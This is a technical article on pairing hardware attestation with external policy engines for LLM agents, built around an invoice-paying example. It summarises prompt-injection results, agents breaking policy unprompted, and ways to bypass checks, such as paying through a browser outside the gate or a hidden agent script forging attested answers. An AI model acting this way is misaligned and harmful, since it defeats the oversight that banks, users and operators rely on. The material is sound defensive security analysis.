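# Combining hardware attestation with policy enforcement for autonomous agents

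## Hardware attestation, policy checks and what joins them

Hardware attestation lets one computer check remotely which software another computer has loaded. It relies on a chip or processor feature in the second computer that records cryptographic hashes of the software and signs them with a key the software cannot read. Policy enforcement means that before a program takes an action with consequences, a separate program compares the action with a set of rules and allows or blocks it. Researchers and engineers now combine the two for autonomous agents, which are AI systems built around a large language model that carry out a task over many steps by calling external tools such as a mailbox, a database or a payment service. The policy check limits what an agent can do, and attestation gives people who do not run the agent, such as a bank, a customer or an auditor, grounds for believing that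 the check was in place.

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices. It reads incoming mail, picks out the supplier's account number and the amount due, and calls a payment tool. The company's policy requires that the account be on a list of approved payees and that no single payment exceed 5,000 euros. A contractor operates the agent on rented cloud machines. Before the bank moves any money, it wants to know that the payment passed both rules.

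### Why the check sits outside the model

The simplest way to apply the policy, writing it into the agent's instructions, leaves the agent open to prompt injection, in which material the agent reads contains hidden instructions meant to change what it does. Strangers write the invoices, and one may include a line saying that the supplier's bank details have changed. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) points out that the operator's instructions, the agent's stored memory and the contents of the invoice all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. If a line in the invoice claims authority, the model cannot verify from the text alone who wrote it.

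The success rate of these attacks varies greatly, which is a reason not to rely on models to resist them. In one of Leong's tests, an attack full of "override" markers never got GPT-5.5 to delete files, while a calm request to clear temporary files, with no claim of authority, worked in 84% of 150 trials. Under another fixed set of conditions, GPT-4.1 made the forbidden call in 16 of 74 trials on one server configuration and 1 of 126 on another. The effectiveness of safety instructions in the prompt also varies. In *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks on network-management agents, such instructions cut attack success to 3.75% on one small open model and left it at 63.75% on another.

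Agents also break rules when nobody is attacking them. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) gave a 26-billion-parameter model an airline's customer-service policy and found that 66.3% of its state-changing tool calls violated it (36.8% on a more lenient reading of one clause). These violations are easy to miss. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) used the same airline setting and found that 78% of a GPT-4o mini agent's failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool raising an error.

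The alternative is a policy engine, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. Reddy and colleagues write theirs as a function

$$g(\text{tool name},\ \text{arguments},\ \text{database state}) \rightarrow \{\text{allow},\ \text{reject}\}$$

with no language model inside it. For the invoice agent the function looks up the account number in the payee list and compares the amount with 5,000. An injected sentence can change what the agent proposes, but it has no effect on how the function evaluates the proposal. When Yu and colleagues put a gate of this kind in front of the airline tools, violations fell from 66.3% of state-changing calls to 2.6%.

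Leong also ran a policy-routing experiment, whose main result needs careful interpretation. The 4,500 trials on GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro consisted of 3,750 attacks and 750 benign requests. The attacks came from five families and were split evenly across five defence conditions. The attack success rate was 18.5% with no defence and 0.0% with full enforcement, where the upper confidence bound was 0.5%.

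The zero is less impressive than it looks, because the experiment assumed that the source labels were correct. Every piece of text came with a label naming its source, and the filter acted on that label before any call to the model, with no cryptographic check of where the text came from. Full enforcement also blocked every benign privileged request from a user or a tool. An invoice agent takes all its payment details from documents that a tool has fetched, so the same setting would block its legitimate payments along with the fraudulent ones.

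Less drastic policies also reduce utility. *ROPE* (2026) compares policies on where the values in a tool call may come from. Without attacks, utility was 18.3% under the strictest policy, which requires every value to appear in the user's own request, and 36.7% under a policy adapted to each task. On a set of banking tasks, Yu and colleagues' gate reduced attack success from 46.5% to zero, but it also reduced the completion of ordinary tasks from 79.2% to 70.8%. It allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or that appeared in the transaction history, so it refused to pay a legitimate bill whose account number appeared only in the bill. A list of approved payees avoids this refusal, but someone has to add each new supplier by hand.

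### How attestation works

A policy engine is software, so whoever controls the machine can replace it. Attestation makes the replacement detectable. Attestation is easiest to understand on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in most business computers.

Hardware attestation starts with measurement. In *Hardware-Enabled Security*, Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2022) define a measurement as a cryptographic hash of a program, a configuration file or some other item. Any change to the item produces a different hash. Each stage of the startup process measures the next one before handing over control. The firmware measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can then measure the policy engine.

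The measurements go into registers inside the TPM. Osborn and Challener (2013), in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution*, explain that software cannot set these registers directly. It can only extend them, by the rule

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $m$ is the new measurement and $\|$ means joining the two values end to end. If the register starts at $R_0$ and the machine loads three components, it ends at $H(H(H(R_0 \| m_1) \| m_2) \| m_3)$. This value depends on every component and on their order. A doctored policy engine cannot erase its own trace either, because the kernel put the engine's hash into the register before the engine ran, and no command takes a hash out again. The scheme does need a trustworthy first link, so manufacturers write-protect the code that performs the first measurement.

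The TPM then provides a quote, a signed statement of the measurements. To request one, the distant party sends a random number, called a nonce. The TPM hashes the register values together with the nonce and signs the result with a key reserved for this purpose. The distant party checks the signature, checks that the nonce is its own, and compares the registers with the reference values that approved software should produce. Without the nonce, the contractor could save a quote on Monday, swap the policy engine on Tuesday and keep sending Monday's quote. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports a gap in this protection in a widely used open-source program for checking quotes.

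The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the Internet's technical standards, has an architecture for remote attestation called RATS. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines three main roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier appraises that evidence, and the relying party acts on the verifier's result. In the invoice example, the attester is the contractor's machine and the relying party is the bank. The verifier could be a specialised service or the bank itself, since one organisation may hold several roles. The verifier receives information from an endorser, usually the hardware's manufacturer, which vouches for the signing key, and from a reference value provider, here the publisher of the policy engine.

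Birkholz and colleagues also note that a nonce proves only that the quote was signed after the verifier chose the nonce. The measurements in the quote may be much older, and the machine's state can change a moment after signing. For example, a hash taken at startup stays the same even if someone alters the running program in memory an hour later.

### TPMs, enclaves and confidential virtual machines

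That last problem is serious for a TPM, because a TPM only records and signs. It doesn't separate the policy engine from the rest of the machine, so an administrator who controls the operating system can read or change the engine's memory while it runs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor that provides this separation by isolating code and data from everything else on the machine, including the operator's own software. It also produces its own quotes. TEEs for remote use come in two main forms.

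An enclave protects part of a single process. Intel's SGX is the best-known example. Little code runs inside an enclave, which keeps the trusted computing base (the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold) small. But developers have to either split their application into protected and unprotected parts or wrap all of it in a compatibility layer, which adds to the trusted computing base. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX support confidential virtual machines instead. These protect an entire virtual machine, including its operating system, so existing software runs unchanged. An agent with its libraries and tools fits much more easily into a confidential virtual machine than into an enclave, but a reviewer has far more code to examine.

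In both forms, the processor hashes the initial contents of the protected memory at launch. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, warns in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that software can add memory pages after launch without changing this measurement. It also notes that cloud providers often supply the virtual machine's first-stage firmware without letting customers inspect it, and that the chain of measurements usually ends once the kernel has started. If the chain ends there, a valid quote may not cover a policy engine installed as an ordinary program, because the engine starts after the kernel.

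A TEE quote can also carry a small amount of data chosen by the program inside. The program can insert a public key, so that the bank can open an encrypted connection and know that it ends inside the measured environment. The program can also insert the hash of a result, so that swapping the result or the quote can be detected. This is called output binding. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), for instance, uses $\text{Hash}(x, r)$, a hash of the program's input $x$ and its output $r$.

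### What goes wrong with only one layer

Suppose the contractor runs a policy engine without attestation. However good the engine is, the contractor can replace it with a program that approves everything. If the engine signs a record of each decision, the replacement can sign records in the same format with the same key. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) objects to signed action records on the grounds that "the witness is also the suspect." *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, describes the common limitation of software-only defences as the fact that anyone with enough privilege below the software can bypass them.

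The reverse case is an attested machine whose policy engine nobody has examined. Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show whether it is any good. ANSSI notes more generally that confidential computing will not help a guest application that has weak passwords or an injection flaw.

The research on gates has less obvious examples. The gates that Reddy and colleagues built fail open, so if a gate crashes, the tool call goes through. They chose this to avoid blocking good calls by accident, which is defensible in an experiment. In a payment system, an attacker who could crash the gate could also get past it, and the measurement would still match its reference value. Leong compared two ways of checking whether a file lies inside a permitted directory. Both would have passed attestation, but the simpler one, which compares path names, would have allowed 34 deletions outside the directory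 through links that pointed elsewhere.

### The five conditions

When five conditions hold, a verifier can conclude from the two layers together that a stated policy permitted a particular action.

1. **Sound hardware.** The TPM or TEE isolates, measures and signs as its manufacturer describes, and nobody has extracted its signing key.
2. **Known code and policy.** The measurements cover the policy engine and the policy it applies, and the verifier knows which program and which rules the reference values stand for.
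3. **Complete mediation.** No action reaches the outside world without passing the policy engine.
4. **A correct policy engine.** The engine allows an action only if the policy, as stated, permits it.
5. **A fresh link between action and quote.** The quote is recent, and it ties this action to this machine state.

Attestation identifies the code and policy, provided that the machine's measurements include the policy. It can also supply the fresh link, through the nonce and the data field. It depends on sound hardware, but it can only trace the signature back to the manufacturer and report the firmware version. Complete mediation depends on how engineers connect the system, and establishing that the policy engine is correct takes review, testing or proof.

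An agent proposes paying an invoice for 1,840 euros from an approved supplier. The policy engine confirms that the account is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit, then writes a short record of the payment and the decision. It then requests an attestation quote whose data field contains a hash of that record joined with a nonce from the bank. The bank's verifier checks the signature, the nonce, the record's hash and the measurements, and the bank pays. This process can fail in several ways.

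The contractor might add its own account to the payee list. If the list is part of the measured configuration, the measurement no longer matches and the bank refuses. But if the engine downloads the list from a database after startup, the quote does not change. Some systems therefore include the policy in the launch measurement.

Or the agent might have a second way to pay. Many agents can operate a web browser, and if this one finds a saved login for the bank's website, it can send money without calling the payment tool. The policy engine's quotes and records remain valid because the payment never went through the engine. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a signed decision record does not by itself establish complete mediation.

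Attestation can help indirectly here. Bartock and colleagues describe how a relying party can encrypt a secret so that only an attested environment can read it. If the bank releases its payment credential this way, and only to the policy engine, a browser session won't have the credential it needs to log in. The bank can also refuse any payment from this customer that arrives without a valid quote.

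The engine might misread a number. In much of Europe, "12.500" means twelve thousand five hundred. An engine that treats the point as a decimal separator reads it as twelve and a half euros, well under the limit, and approves the payment. The attestation quote is valid and the engine is the one the bank expected, but the policy did not permit the payment.

Hardware failure is the hardest case for a verifier to notice. Someone who has extracted the signing key can produce genuine-looking quotes for any software. ANSSI notes that hardware attacks have exposed such keys, and that manufacturers exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to resist. The contractor in this example rents its machines from a cloud provider, so the bank also has to trust whoever has access to the building.

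Even with all five conditions in place, the bank learns only that the payment complied with the policy, not that the policy is a good one. The two rules in the example set no limit on the daily total, so ten payments of 4,900 euros to the same approved account would all pass. They also allow the company to pay an approved supplier for goods that never arrived.

Tests of working gates have shown the same limit. Yu and colleagues' banking gate blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attack cases the agent sent the injected payment to another payee already in the account's history, which the policy allowed. Leong tested attacks through a legitimate channel on an agent that already had permission to delete files in one directory. In 31 of 42 trials the agent deleted files there at the attacker's request, and the external check allowed the deletions because the agent had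 permission to make them.

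## Binding a policy to a measured machine: remote-access control and Confidential Containers

Companies had a version of the bank's problem two decades ago with their employees' laptops. An employee typed a password, and the laptop connected to the office network through an encrypted tunnel. The company then could not tell whether the employee or a malicious program on the laptop was sending the requests. In *Attestation-based Policy Enforcement for Remote Access*, Sailer, Jaeger and colleagues (2004) built a Linux system that made access depend on the laptop's software as well as the password.

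### Network access that depends on the client's software

In this system, the laptop's kernel hashes every program, library and kernel module before loading it, adds the hash to a list and extends a TPM register with the hash. An ordinary desktop produced between 400 and 550 entries. The company's access server receives the list and a TPM quote, checks that they agree, and looks up each hash in a database of about 25,000 known files. The database marks software as malicious, open to attack over the network or through local files, or acceptable. The server uses these marks to assign the laptop an integrity level, and each access rule can require a minimum level.

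The company also has rules that only the laptop can apply, such as which network services a program may use. A firewall in the laptop's kernel intercepts every IP packet and queries a policy program, which makes a decision using a local copy of the company's policy database. The hashes that the server checks therefore include those of the kernel (which contains the firewall), the policy program, its configuration file and the database. The policy program hashes the configuration file and the database before loading them, so a change to a single rule shows up in the next quote.

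A hash in the list proves only that the policy program ran at some point, and it may have exited since. But the kernel is certainly running, and its firewall by default allows only the traffic needed to fetch the policy database, so a laptop whose policy program never responds can reach almost nothing. By contrast, the gates that Reddy and colleagues built let a call through when they crash.

Sailer and colleagues also judged complete mediation by examining what each kernel build could do and recording the result next to its hash. A kernel with modem support got a medium rating, because a modem can carry non-IP traffic, which bypasses the firewall. A kernel with wireless, Bluetooth and infrared got a low rating, and one with only wired Ethernet, no loadable modules and no serial port got a high rating. A reviewer could do the same for the invoice agent by confirming that a software image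 contains no web browser and recording this next to the image's hash.

The first full check of a laptop took about three seconds. Fetching a newly signed register value afterwards took a fifth of a second, fast enough for the server to repeat the check during a connection. The firewall added about 4% to the round-trip time of TCP traffic.

### Why a list of hashes reveals little about behaviour

All of this required someone to have classified the 25,000 files. Haldar, Chandra and Franz objected in *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004) that a hash identifies only the executable, while the relying party wants to know how the program behaves. To infer that behaviour from the executable, the relying party has to trust the vendor's description. The lists also become unmanageable because users install patches in different combinations. A program with ten independent patches has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$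 possible versions, each with its own hash.

Haldar and colleagues' alternative is to attest the language runtime that runs the program, such as a Java virtual machine, and have the runtime check the program's behaviour. The relying party can supply its own checking code for the runtime to apply. In the prototype, a modified Java runtime passed a file-sharing program's outgoing messages through a "protocol watcher" supplied by the relying party. The watcher ensured that a machine announced only its own network address and offered only files it had, since false messages of either sort can direct a flood of traffic at a victim. Sending 5,000 messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without the watcher, so the checks added little time. No trusted hardware was available to the researchers, so their chain of certificates started at the operating system, and a hostile owner of the machine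 could have defeated the checks.

A policy engine runs inside an attested environment and checks the actions of the program under it. The hash confirms which engine is running, so the program can change without anyone updating a list of approved hashes. AI agents need this division more than file-sharing programs do, because nobody can tell from the hash of a language model's weights which payment the model will propose.

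In *PRIMA*, Jaeger, Sailer and Shankar (2006), two of whom worked on the laptop system, describe two faults in its approach. A hash taken when a sound program loads cannot show whether the program later read harmful data from the network. The approach also causes false alarms, because the verifier must distrust the whole machine if an administrator runs an unknown script, even one that cannot affect the application that matters.

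PRIMA adds the operating system's mandatory access control policy to the measurements. This policy gives every process a label and states what processes with each label may read and write. From it the verifier builds a graph with an edge from label $s$ to label $t$ whenever $t$ can read something that $s$ can modify. Let $E$ be the set of edges, $T$ the labels that must be trustworthy, and $F$ the special labels that a trusted program takes on only while it runs code for filtering untrusted input. The graph passes if

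$$(s,t) \in E \ \text{and}\ t \in T \ \Rightarrow\ s \in T \cup F$$

PRIMA also hashes each trusted program together with its label, so that the verifier knows which code ran in which role.

On the invoice agent's machine, the policy engine would belong in $T$, but the agent would not, because it reads mail from strangers. The agent's proposals could then reach the engine only through an interface that filters them. A permission that let the agent write to the payee list would fail the test, but a list of file hashes would be the same with or without that permission.

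But Jaeger and colleagues ran into a practical problem. Administrators change access policies more often than vendors change programs, so a verifier may not recognise a policy's hash and may need the policy itself, which was over a megabyte on their system. The same problem later arose with containers.

### From policy text to key release

Confidential Containers is an open-source project for running containers (applications packaged with their libraries) inside confidential virtual machines. It builds on Kata Containers, which gives each pod its own virtual machine. A pod is a group of containers that Kubernetes, the most common container management system, starts together. Inside the virtual machine, the Kata agent, a small ordinary program with no language model, starts containers and runs commands when the host requests it.

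The TEE exists to keep the host out, but nothing can start unless the host can send requests. A Kata agent policy determines which requests the Kata agent carries out. According to Confidential Containers' *Init-Data*, the policy can limit which container images start, which commands run inside them, and which files go in or out. The policy is written in Rego, which is also used by Omega, a platform for running autonomous agents in a confidential virtual machine.

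Suppose the contractor packages the invoice agent and its payment policy engine as one container image. The Kata policy permits that image, identified by its hash, and refuses all commands. It then goes through these steps:

1. The contractor puts the policy into a launch data file, along with settings such as the address of the service that holds the keys, and attaches the file to the pod's description.
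2. When the pod starts, Kata hashes the file, and the host places the digest in a hardware field. On Intel TDX this is MRCONFIGID, with room for 48 bytes, and on AMD SEV-SNP it is HOSTDATA, with room for 32.
3. Software inside the virtual machine hashes the file it has received and compares the result with the field. If they differ, the pod does not start.
4. The processor includes the field in every quote it signs for this virtual machine.
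5. When the pod asks for a secret, a verifier checks the quote, including the digest, and a key broker releases the secret only if the result satisfies its rules.

A talk at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, explained that the policy is carried in launch data because it is specific to each workload, while many workloads share one virtual machine image.

The untrusted host supplies the digest. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* explains that AMD's security processor copies HOSTDATA into the report without interpreting it. The host still gains nothing by altering the policy. If it supplies the right digest with an altered policy, the comparison in step 3 fails. If it supplies the altered policy's own digest, the pod starts, but the quote carries a value that the verifier does not recognise, and the key broker withholds the secret. Removing the comparison from the guest software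 would change the launch measurement, which covers the guest's kernel and initial file system.

The service that releases keys is usually Trustee, from the same project. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes its three parts: a key broker that receives requests, an attestation service that checks evidence, and a store of reference values. By default, Trustee refuses any requester that has not presented valid TEE evidence. Its release rules are separate from the Kata policy, which restricts the host's requests to the virtual machine. The release rules determine whether the virtual machine receives the secret, which in the example could be the bank's payment credential.

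This arrangement addresses ANSSI's concern about measurements that end at the kernel. The quote covers the launch data, which identifies the container image by its hash, and the image contains the payment policy engine. But the chain still has gaps, and Edgeless Systems, whose Contrast product uses the same mechanism, lists several in its own policy checks. The host can start containers in any order or omit some, so if a contractor puts the policy engine in a separate container from the agent, the host might never start it. Nothing checks the integrity of files mounted from outside the image either, so a payee list mounted this way is as exposed as one downloaded after startup.

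The Kata policy does not control what the invoice agent does once it is running. The Kata agent does not block payments from an approved image, so only the payment policy engine inside the image can stop them.

### Adding one command

Now suppose that the contractor wants to look up the kernel version while the pod is running. The original policy refuses every command with the line `default ExecProcessRequest := false`. The contractor keeps that line and adds an exception:

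```
ExecProcessRequest if {
    command := concat(" ", input.process.Args)
    command == "uname -r"
}
```

The digest of the launch data is now different. The pod still starts, because the file and the hardware field match. But Trustee has no reference value for the new digest, so the pod gets no secrets until Trustee's administrator approves the digest.

A workshop by Confidential DevHub's *Custom initdata* goes through such a change on Microsoft's Azure cloud. There the digest goes into register 8 of a virtual TPM, which the cloud provides in software, instead of HOSTDATA. The register starts at zero, so the new reference value follows from the usual rule for extending a register:

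$$R_8 = H(0 \,\|\, H(\text{launch data}))$$

After the administrator had added this value to Trustee's list and the pod had started with the new launch data, a permitted command ran, and the Kata agent refused `ls` and `bash`. In the workshop, the administrator appends the new value to the old ones, so Trustee accepts both the old and new policies. If a change is meant to close a security hole, the administrator also has to delete the old value. Otherwise the contractor can keep launching pods with the faulty policy and receiving keys.

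The workshop's policy permits one more command, which fetches a secret from Trustee and prints it. Anyone entitled to run commands in the pod can then read a secret that attestation was protecting. The workshop exposes only a sample secret, and does so deliberately, but a policy's digest alone doesn't show whether the policy permits this command or a harmless one such as `uname -r`.

Permissive policies have also been the default. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* warns customers not to use the default policy in production and tells them to at least disable command execution, since a cluster administrator could otherwise read sensitive data. Red Hat's developers later switched to a restrictive default, which they describe in *Implement 'Secure by Default' Kata Agent Policy for all CoCo Deployments*.

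### Judging a policy that arrives as a digest

A digest lets a verifier recognise a policy that has already been reviewed, but doesn't help it evaluate a new one. A contractor running the invoice agent for 200 companies, each with its own settings, could need 200 reference values and another for every change.

*TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad et al., 2026) reports that Trustee's appraisal rules receive only the policy's digest, not its text. According to Confidential Containers' documentation, however, the attestation service adds verified claims about the launch data to its result, and the release rules can check them. Even if that is right, someone would have to turn the policy's Rego code into facts such as "permits no commands". TrustMee does this for policies written by genpolicy, a tool that creates a Kata policy from a pod's description.

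The tool builds every policy by copying a block of rules unchanged from a template and appending a block of data with the deployment's permitted images, commands and debug settings. In TrustMee, a lower component verifies the TDX or SEV-SNP quote. An upper component confirms that the digest of the launch data matches MRCONFIGID or HOSTDATA, checks the hash of the rules against a list of approved templates, and reads the data block. It then reports the permitted images, permitted commands and debug settings as separate claims.

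If the contractor adds `uname -r` through the data block, the list of permitted commands grows by one but the hash of the rules stays the same. The verifier's owner can write an appraisal rule that accepts harmless commands and rejects any that fetch secrets, without registering a new digest each time the list changes.

When a policy's template is not on the approved list, the component sets a flag to false, reports the other claims as usual and leaves the appraisal rules to determine whether to accept the policy. An appraisal rule that checked the list of permitted commands but not the flag would accept a policy whose list is empty, even if the policy's own rules ignore that list and allow everything.

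TrustMee also has the attested machine specify the program that checks its evidence, so a verifier can support a new kind of evidence without installing new trusted code. A compromised machine could specify a program that approves false evidence. The verifier therefore hashes the program before running it in a sandbox, and puts the hash in the signed result along with the signer's key, if there is one. The appraisal rules must then accept only known programs. An approved program with a bug can still report false claims, and the sandbox must keep the program contained. The sandbox's compiler has had two flaws, in 2021 and 2023, that could have let code escape.

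Sadri Sinaki and colleagues ran the policy check successfully but did not time it. Their timings cover only the hardware components, over 50 runs per setting, with the components already in memory and no network delay. For SEV-SNP, TrustMee's verification took 3.67 times as long as Trustee's built-in version, or 1.47 times as long (less than 3 milliseconds extra) when the host did the cryptography. For TDX and SGX, TrustMee was 3.3% and 6.7% faster than Trustee, but it used a different library for checking Intel quotes. Against built-in code using the same library, it was 3.17 and 2.7 times slower. Compiling a component for the first time took about half a second for SEV-SNP and a quarter of a second for TDX. These delays would matter little for a pod that fetches its keys once at startup and more for a bank that verified a fresh quote for every payment, though a few milliseconds are small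 next to most network delays.

For the bank, the more important limitation is that the claims include the hash of the permitted image but nothing about its contents, so it still cannot learn the 5,000-euro limit or the payee list from them. TrustMee's layers can be stacked, so someone could write another component that reads the payment policy and reports its limits. This would not require changing the verifier, but the bank would have to be persuaded to trust the new component.

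### Signed policies and measured policies

The other way to avoid a long list of digests is to have someone sign each policy. If the bank trusts the company's finance department, it can store the department's public key and accept any policy with a valid signature. According to Sadri Sinaki and colleagues, Google's Confidential Space already does this for container images, so customers don't have to register a new hash for every release. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, use signed constraint profiles for AI agents on supercomputers and tie each profile to a particular job number.

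A signature shows who approved a policy, and a measurement shows what the machine loaded, so neither can replace the other. The contractor could keep a signed policy on disk while the engine applied a different one, and the signature would still verify. A digest in a quote proves that the engine loaded certain rules, but the contractor may have written those rules without anyone's approval.

Signatures also remain valid after the signer replaces a policy. Suppose the finance department signs a limit of 50,000 euros by mistake and replaces it with 5,000 the next day. The contractor can still present the first version, and a bank that checks only the signer will accept it. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues discuss this rollback problem for TrustMee's checking programs, and their reasoning also applies to policies. A verifier can prevent rollback by accepting only one exact hash. If it instead accepts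 anything from a given signer, it needs expiry dates and a way to revoke old signatures, and it leaves the choice of version to the signer.

The two methods work well together. The launch data can contain the finance department's public key, and the measured policy engine can refuse any policy the department hasn't signed. The quote then proves that this restriction was in force. If the engine also puts the hash of the current policy into the quote's data field, the bank learns which approved version the engine was applying.

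### Fixed at launch or open to updates

HOSTDATA and MRCONFIGID are set when the virtual machine starts, so they suit a policy that stays the same until the machine stops. Kata's SetPolicyRequest can also give the Kata agent a policy while the pod is running. In an older version of Contrast, Edgeless Systems used this request to deliver the policy at startup, and the Kata agent compared the policy's digest with the hardware field. Without such a comparison, a host that could send the request later might replace the policy while every quote still showed the original digest. The base policy in Red Hat's *Update kata-agent policy docs for CoCo* refuses the request.

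A fixed policy is easy to verify, but every change means restarting the pod and approving a new digest. That is tolerable for a list of permitted commands, but a payee list may change several times a week, and when a supplier's account is compromised, the company wants to block it within minutes. Withdrawing the old reference value from Trustee would not be enough, because it would only stop Trustee from releasing the payment credential to pods that request it later. A pod that already had the credential would keep it until it expired or the bank cancelled it.

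Sailer and colleagues allowed policy updates. The company's policy server notified each laptop when the central database changed, and the laptop fetched a new copy. An attacker could suppress the notification and leave the laptop with outdated rules. The policy program measured the database, so the access server could tell from the hash that the copy was out of date. Under this scheme, a verifier must know which version is current and ask for evidence again after each change, since a quote taken before the change cannot reveal a missed update.

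For the invoice agent, a mixture of the two seems best. The 5,000-euro limit and the rule that payees must be on the list rarely change, so they can go into the measured launch data or the image it names. The payee list can be a signed file with a version number and a short expiry time, and the policy engine can include the file's hash in the evidence for each payment. If the contractor withholds an update that removes a supplier, the bank can refuse payments that rely on the old list as soon as it knows the newer version number. Even if the bank doesn't know it, the old list stops working when it expires.

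## Proof-of-Guardrail: a public safety check around a private agent

The contractor in the invoice example may be willing to publish its payment policy engine but not its agent, because it sells the agent's prompts and workflow. If both are in one container image, the bank cannot review everything the image's hash covers without seeing the agent. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, from Sahara AI and the University of Southern California, separates the two. An enclave starts a public program, which the platform measures, and the private agent is then loaded without being measured.

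*Proof-of-Guardrail* is designed for a different user, someone chatting with an agent that a stranger runs on a platform such as Telegram. The developer claims that a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls for safety, screens every answer. The project page gives the example of a fictional finance assistant that advertises fact-checked answers. Its developer has secretly switched off the fact check and written a hidden prompt telling the model to promote the company's own stock, exaggerating if needed, and users see only confident advice. An outside auditor could inspect the agent, but *Proof-of-Guardrail* argues that no single auditor has everyone's trust when agents operate across many platforms.

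### A measured wrapper with a secret inside

Call the guardrail $g$, the private agent $A$ and the user's message $x$. The developer promises a response $r = g(x, A)$, meaning that the guardrail moderates both the agent's output and its intermediate steps. A dishonest developer could return the output of $A$ alone, or weaken $g$. To make this detectable, the team puts $g$ inside a wrapper program $f$ with public source code:

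1. The developer starts $f$ in the enclave, and the platform records its measurement $m$.
2. The developer passes $A$ to $f$ as a secret input, which does not affect $m$.
3. For each message $x$, $f$ runs the agent, applies the guardrail and obtains $r$.
4. $f$ requests a quote that contains $m$ and the hash $d = \text{Hash}(x, r)$.

Anyone can see from the source of $f$ that a response's hash goes into a quote only after the guardrail has run. The developer can rewrite the agent's prompts without needing a new reference value. Haldar and colleagues separated a trusted runtime from a changeable program in the same way.

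The user can check the result offline. In the Telegram demonstration, the user types a command in the chat to get the quote, then verifies its signature up to Amazon's root certificate. Next, the user compares the measurement with an expected value, which should come from the released software image or from rebuilding the source. A user who copies the expected value from the developer's website learns only that the developer is running whatever program has that hash. Finally, the user hashes the response and checks that it matches the hash in the quote.

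The demonstration's project page directs users to a register called PCR2, which covers the application code. The quote also contains PCR0, a hash of the whole enclave image, including its Linux kernel. A careful verifier at a bank would check both, since a modified kernel could interfere with the guardrail even if the guardrail's own code were unchanged.

The Telegram version also leaves $x$ out of the hash, so a developer could present "Yes, that's safe", given in reply to a harmless question, as the answer to a dangerous one. The design has no nonce chosen by the user, although the quote has a timestamp. Including $x$ in the hash would solve both problems if the user added a random string to the message.

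### Tests with OpenClaw

The team tested the design on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and posts messages on its owner's behalf, with GPT-5.1 as its model. The agent ran in AWS Nitro Enclaves, where Amazon's hypervisor provides the isolation, so users must trust Amazon as well as the wrapper. Inside the enclave, OpenClaw's only configured model server is a local proxy that intercepts inputs, tool calls and outputs and applies the guardrail to them. A second local program, the attestation server, takes text and returns an attestation quote containing the text's hash.

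The team simulated three kinds of tampering, changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the quote in 100 and the response in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time. These trials confirm that the hashes and signatures work, but none tested a hostile agent attacking the wrapper from inside the enclave.

The delays were modest for a chatbot. The safety check took 547 milliseconds instead of 421 with Llama Guard 3, a small model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and 20.4 seconds instead of 16.0 with Loki, a tool that looks up an answer's factual claims on the web. Generating responses took 38% longer in the Llama Guard 3 experiment and 25% longer in the Loki experiment, but these percentages are rough because response times varied widely between messages. Making a quote took about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took about 5.

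The enclave needed a machine costing \$0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the \$0.0104 for a small ordinary instance that can run OpenClaw. Over a month, that is about \$140 instead of \$8. The enclave costs more mainly because Nitro keeps its entire runtime, including the kernel, in memory. A developer who already rents a larger machine would face a smaller increase.

### Valid proof of a mistaken check

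Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe examples in the team's test, and 59% of the examples it flagged were in fact unsafe. The F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.56. Nearly half of the unsafe material would therefore have passed the guardrail with a valid quote. Loki caught 81% of false claims but also rejected 39% of true ones.

Those figures come from ordinary test data, and a dishonest developer can do much better than chance at evading the guardrail. Because the guardrail has to be public for users to recognise its measurement, the developer can run a copy privately and adjust the agent's prompts until misleading answers get through. The finance assistant could promote its stock this way and attach a genuine attestation quote to every answer. The team warns against advertising proof of guardrail execution as proof of safety. It recommends that users insist on guardrails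 that researchers have tested with shared benchmarks and deliberate attacks, because few users can judge a guardrail from its code.

The bank's rules suit this design better. A 5,000-euro limit and a payee list don't rely on a language model that the contractor could manipulate, so publishing them reveals little that the contractor could exploit. The contractor could still find a bug in the published rules, such as the misread "12.500", but the bank's reviewers would have the same chance to find it first.

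### Keeping the agent away from the guardrail

The harder problem is that the agent and the guardrail share an enclave, which protects them from outsiders but not from each other.

Suppose the finance agent arrives with a script of its own. The script might shut down the proxy or contact another model directly. It could also send any sentence to the attestation server, which would presumably return a genuine quote for an answer that the guardrail never saw. The measurement would still match, because the platform took it before the agent arrived, and all of the user's checks would succeed. In *ClawGuard*, a post about the prototype, the team's first author, Jin, makes the guarantee conditional on "no arbitrary command execution inside the enclave". Plans for future work include stronger limits on execution.

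As a remedy, Proof-of-Guardrail proposes accepting only "non-executable prompt artifacts" (prompts and similar text) from the developer and fixing every vulnerability in the wrapper. The invoice contractor could then keep its prompts secret but could not add a private program for reading invoices or a private connector to a supplier database. It would have to either put such code in the public wrapper, where competitors could read it and every update would change the measurement, or run it as a remote service, which the enclave's quote would not cover.

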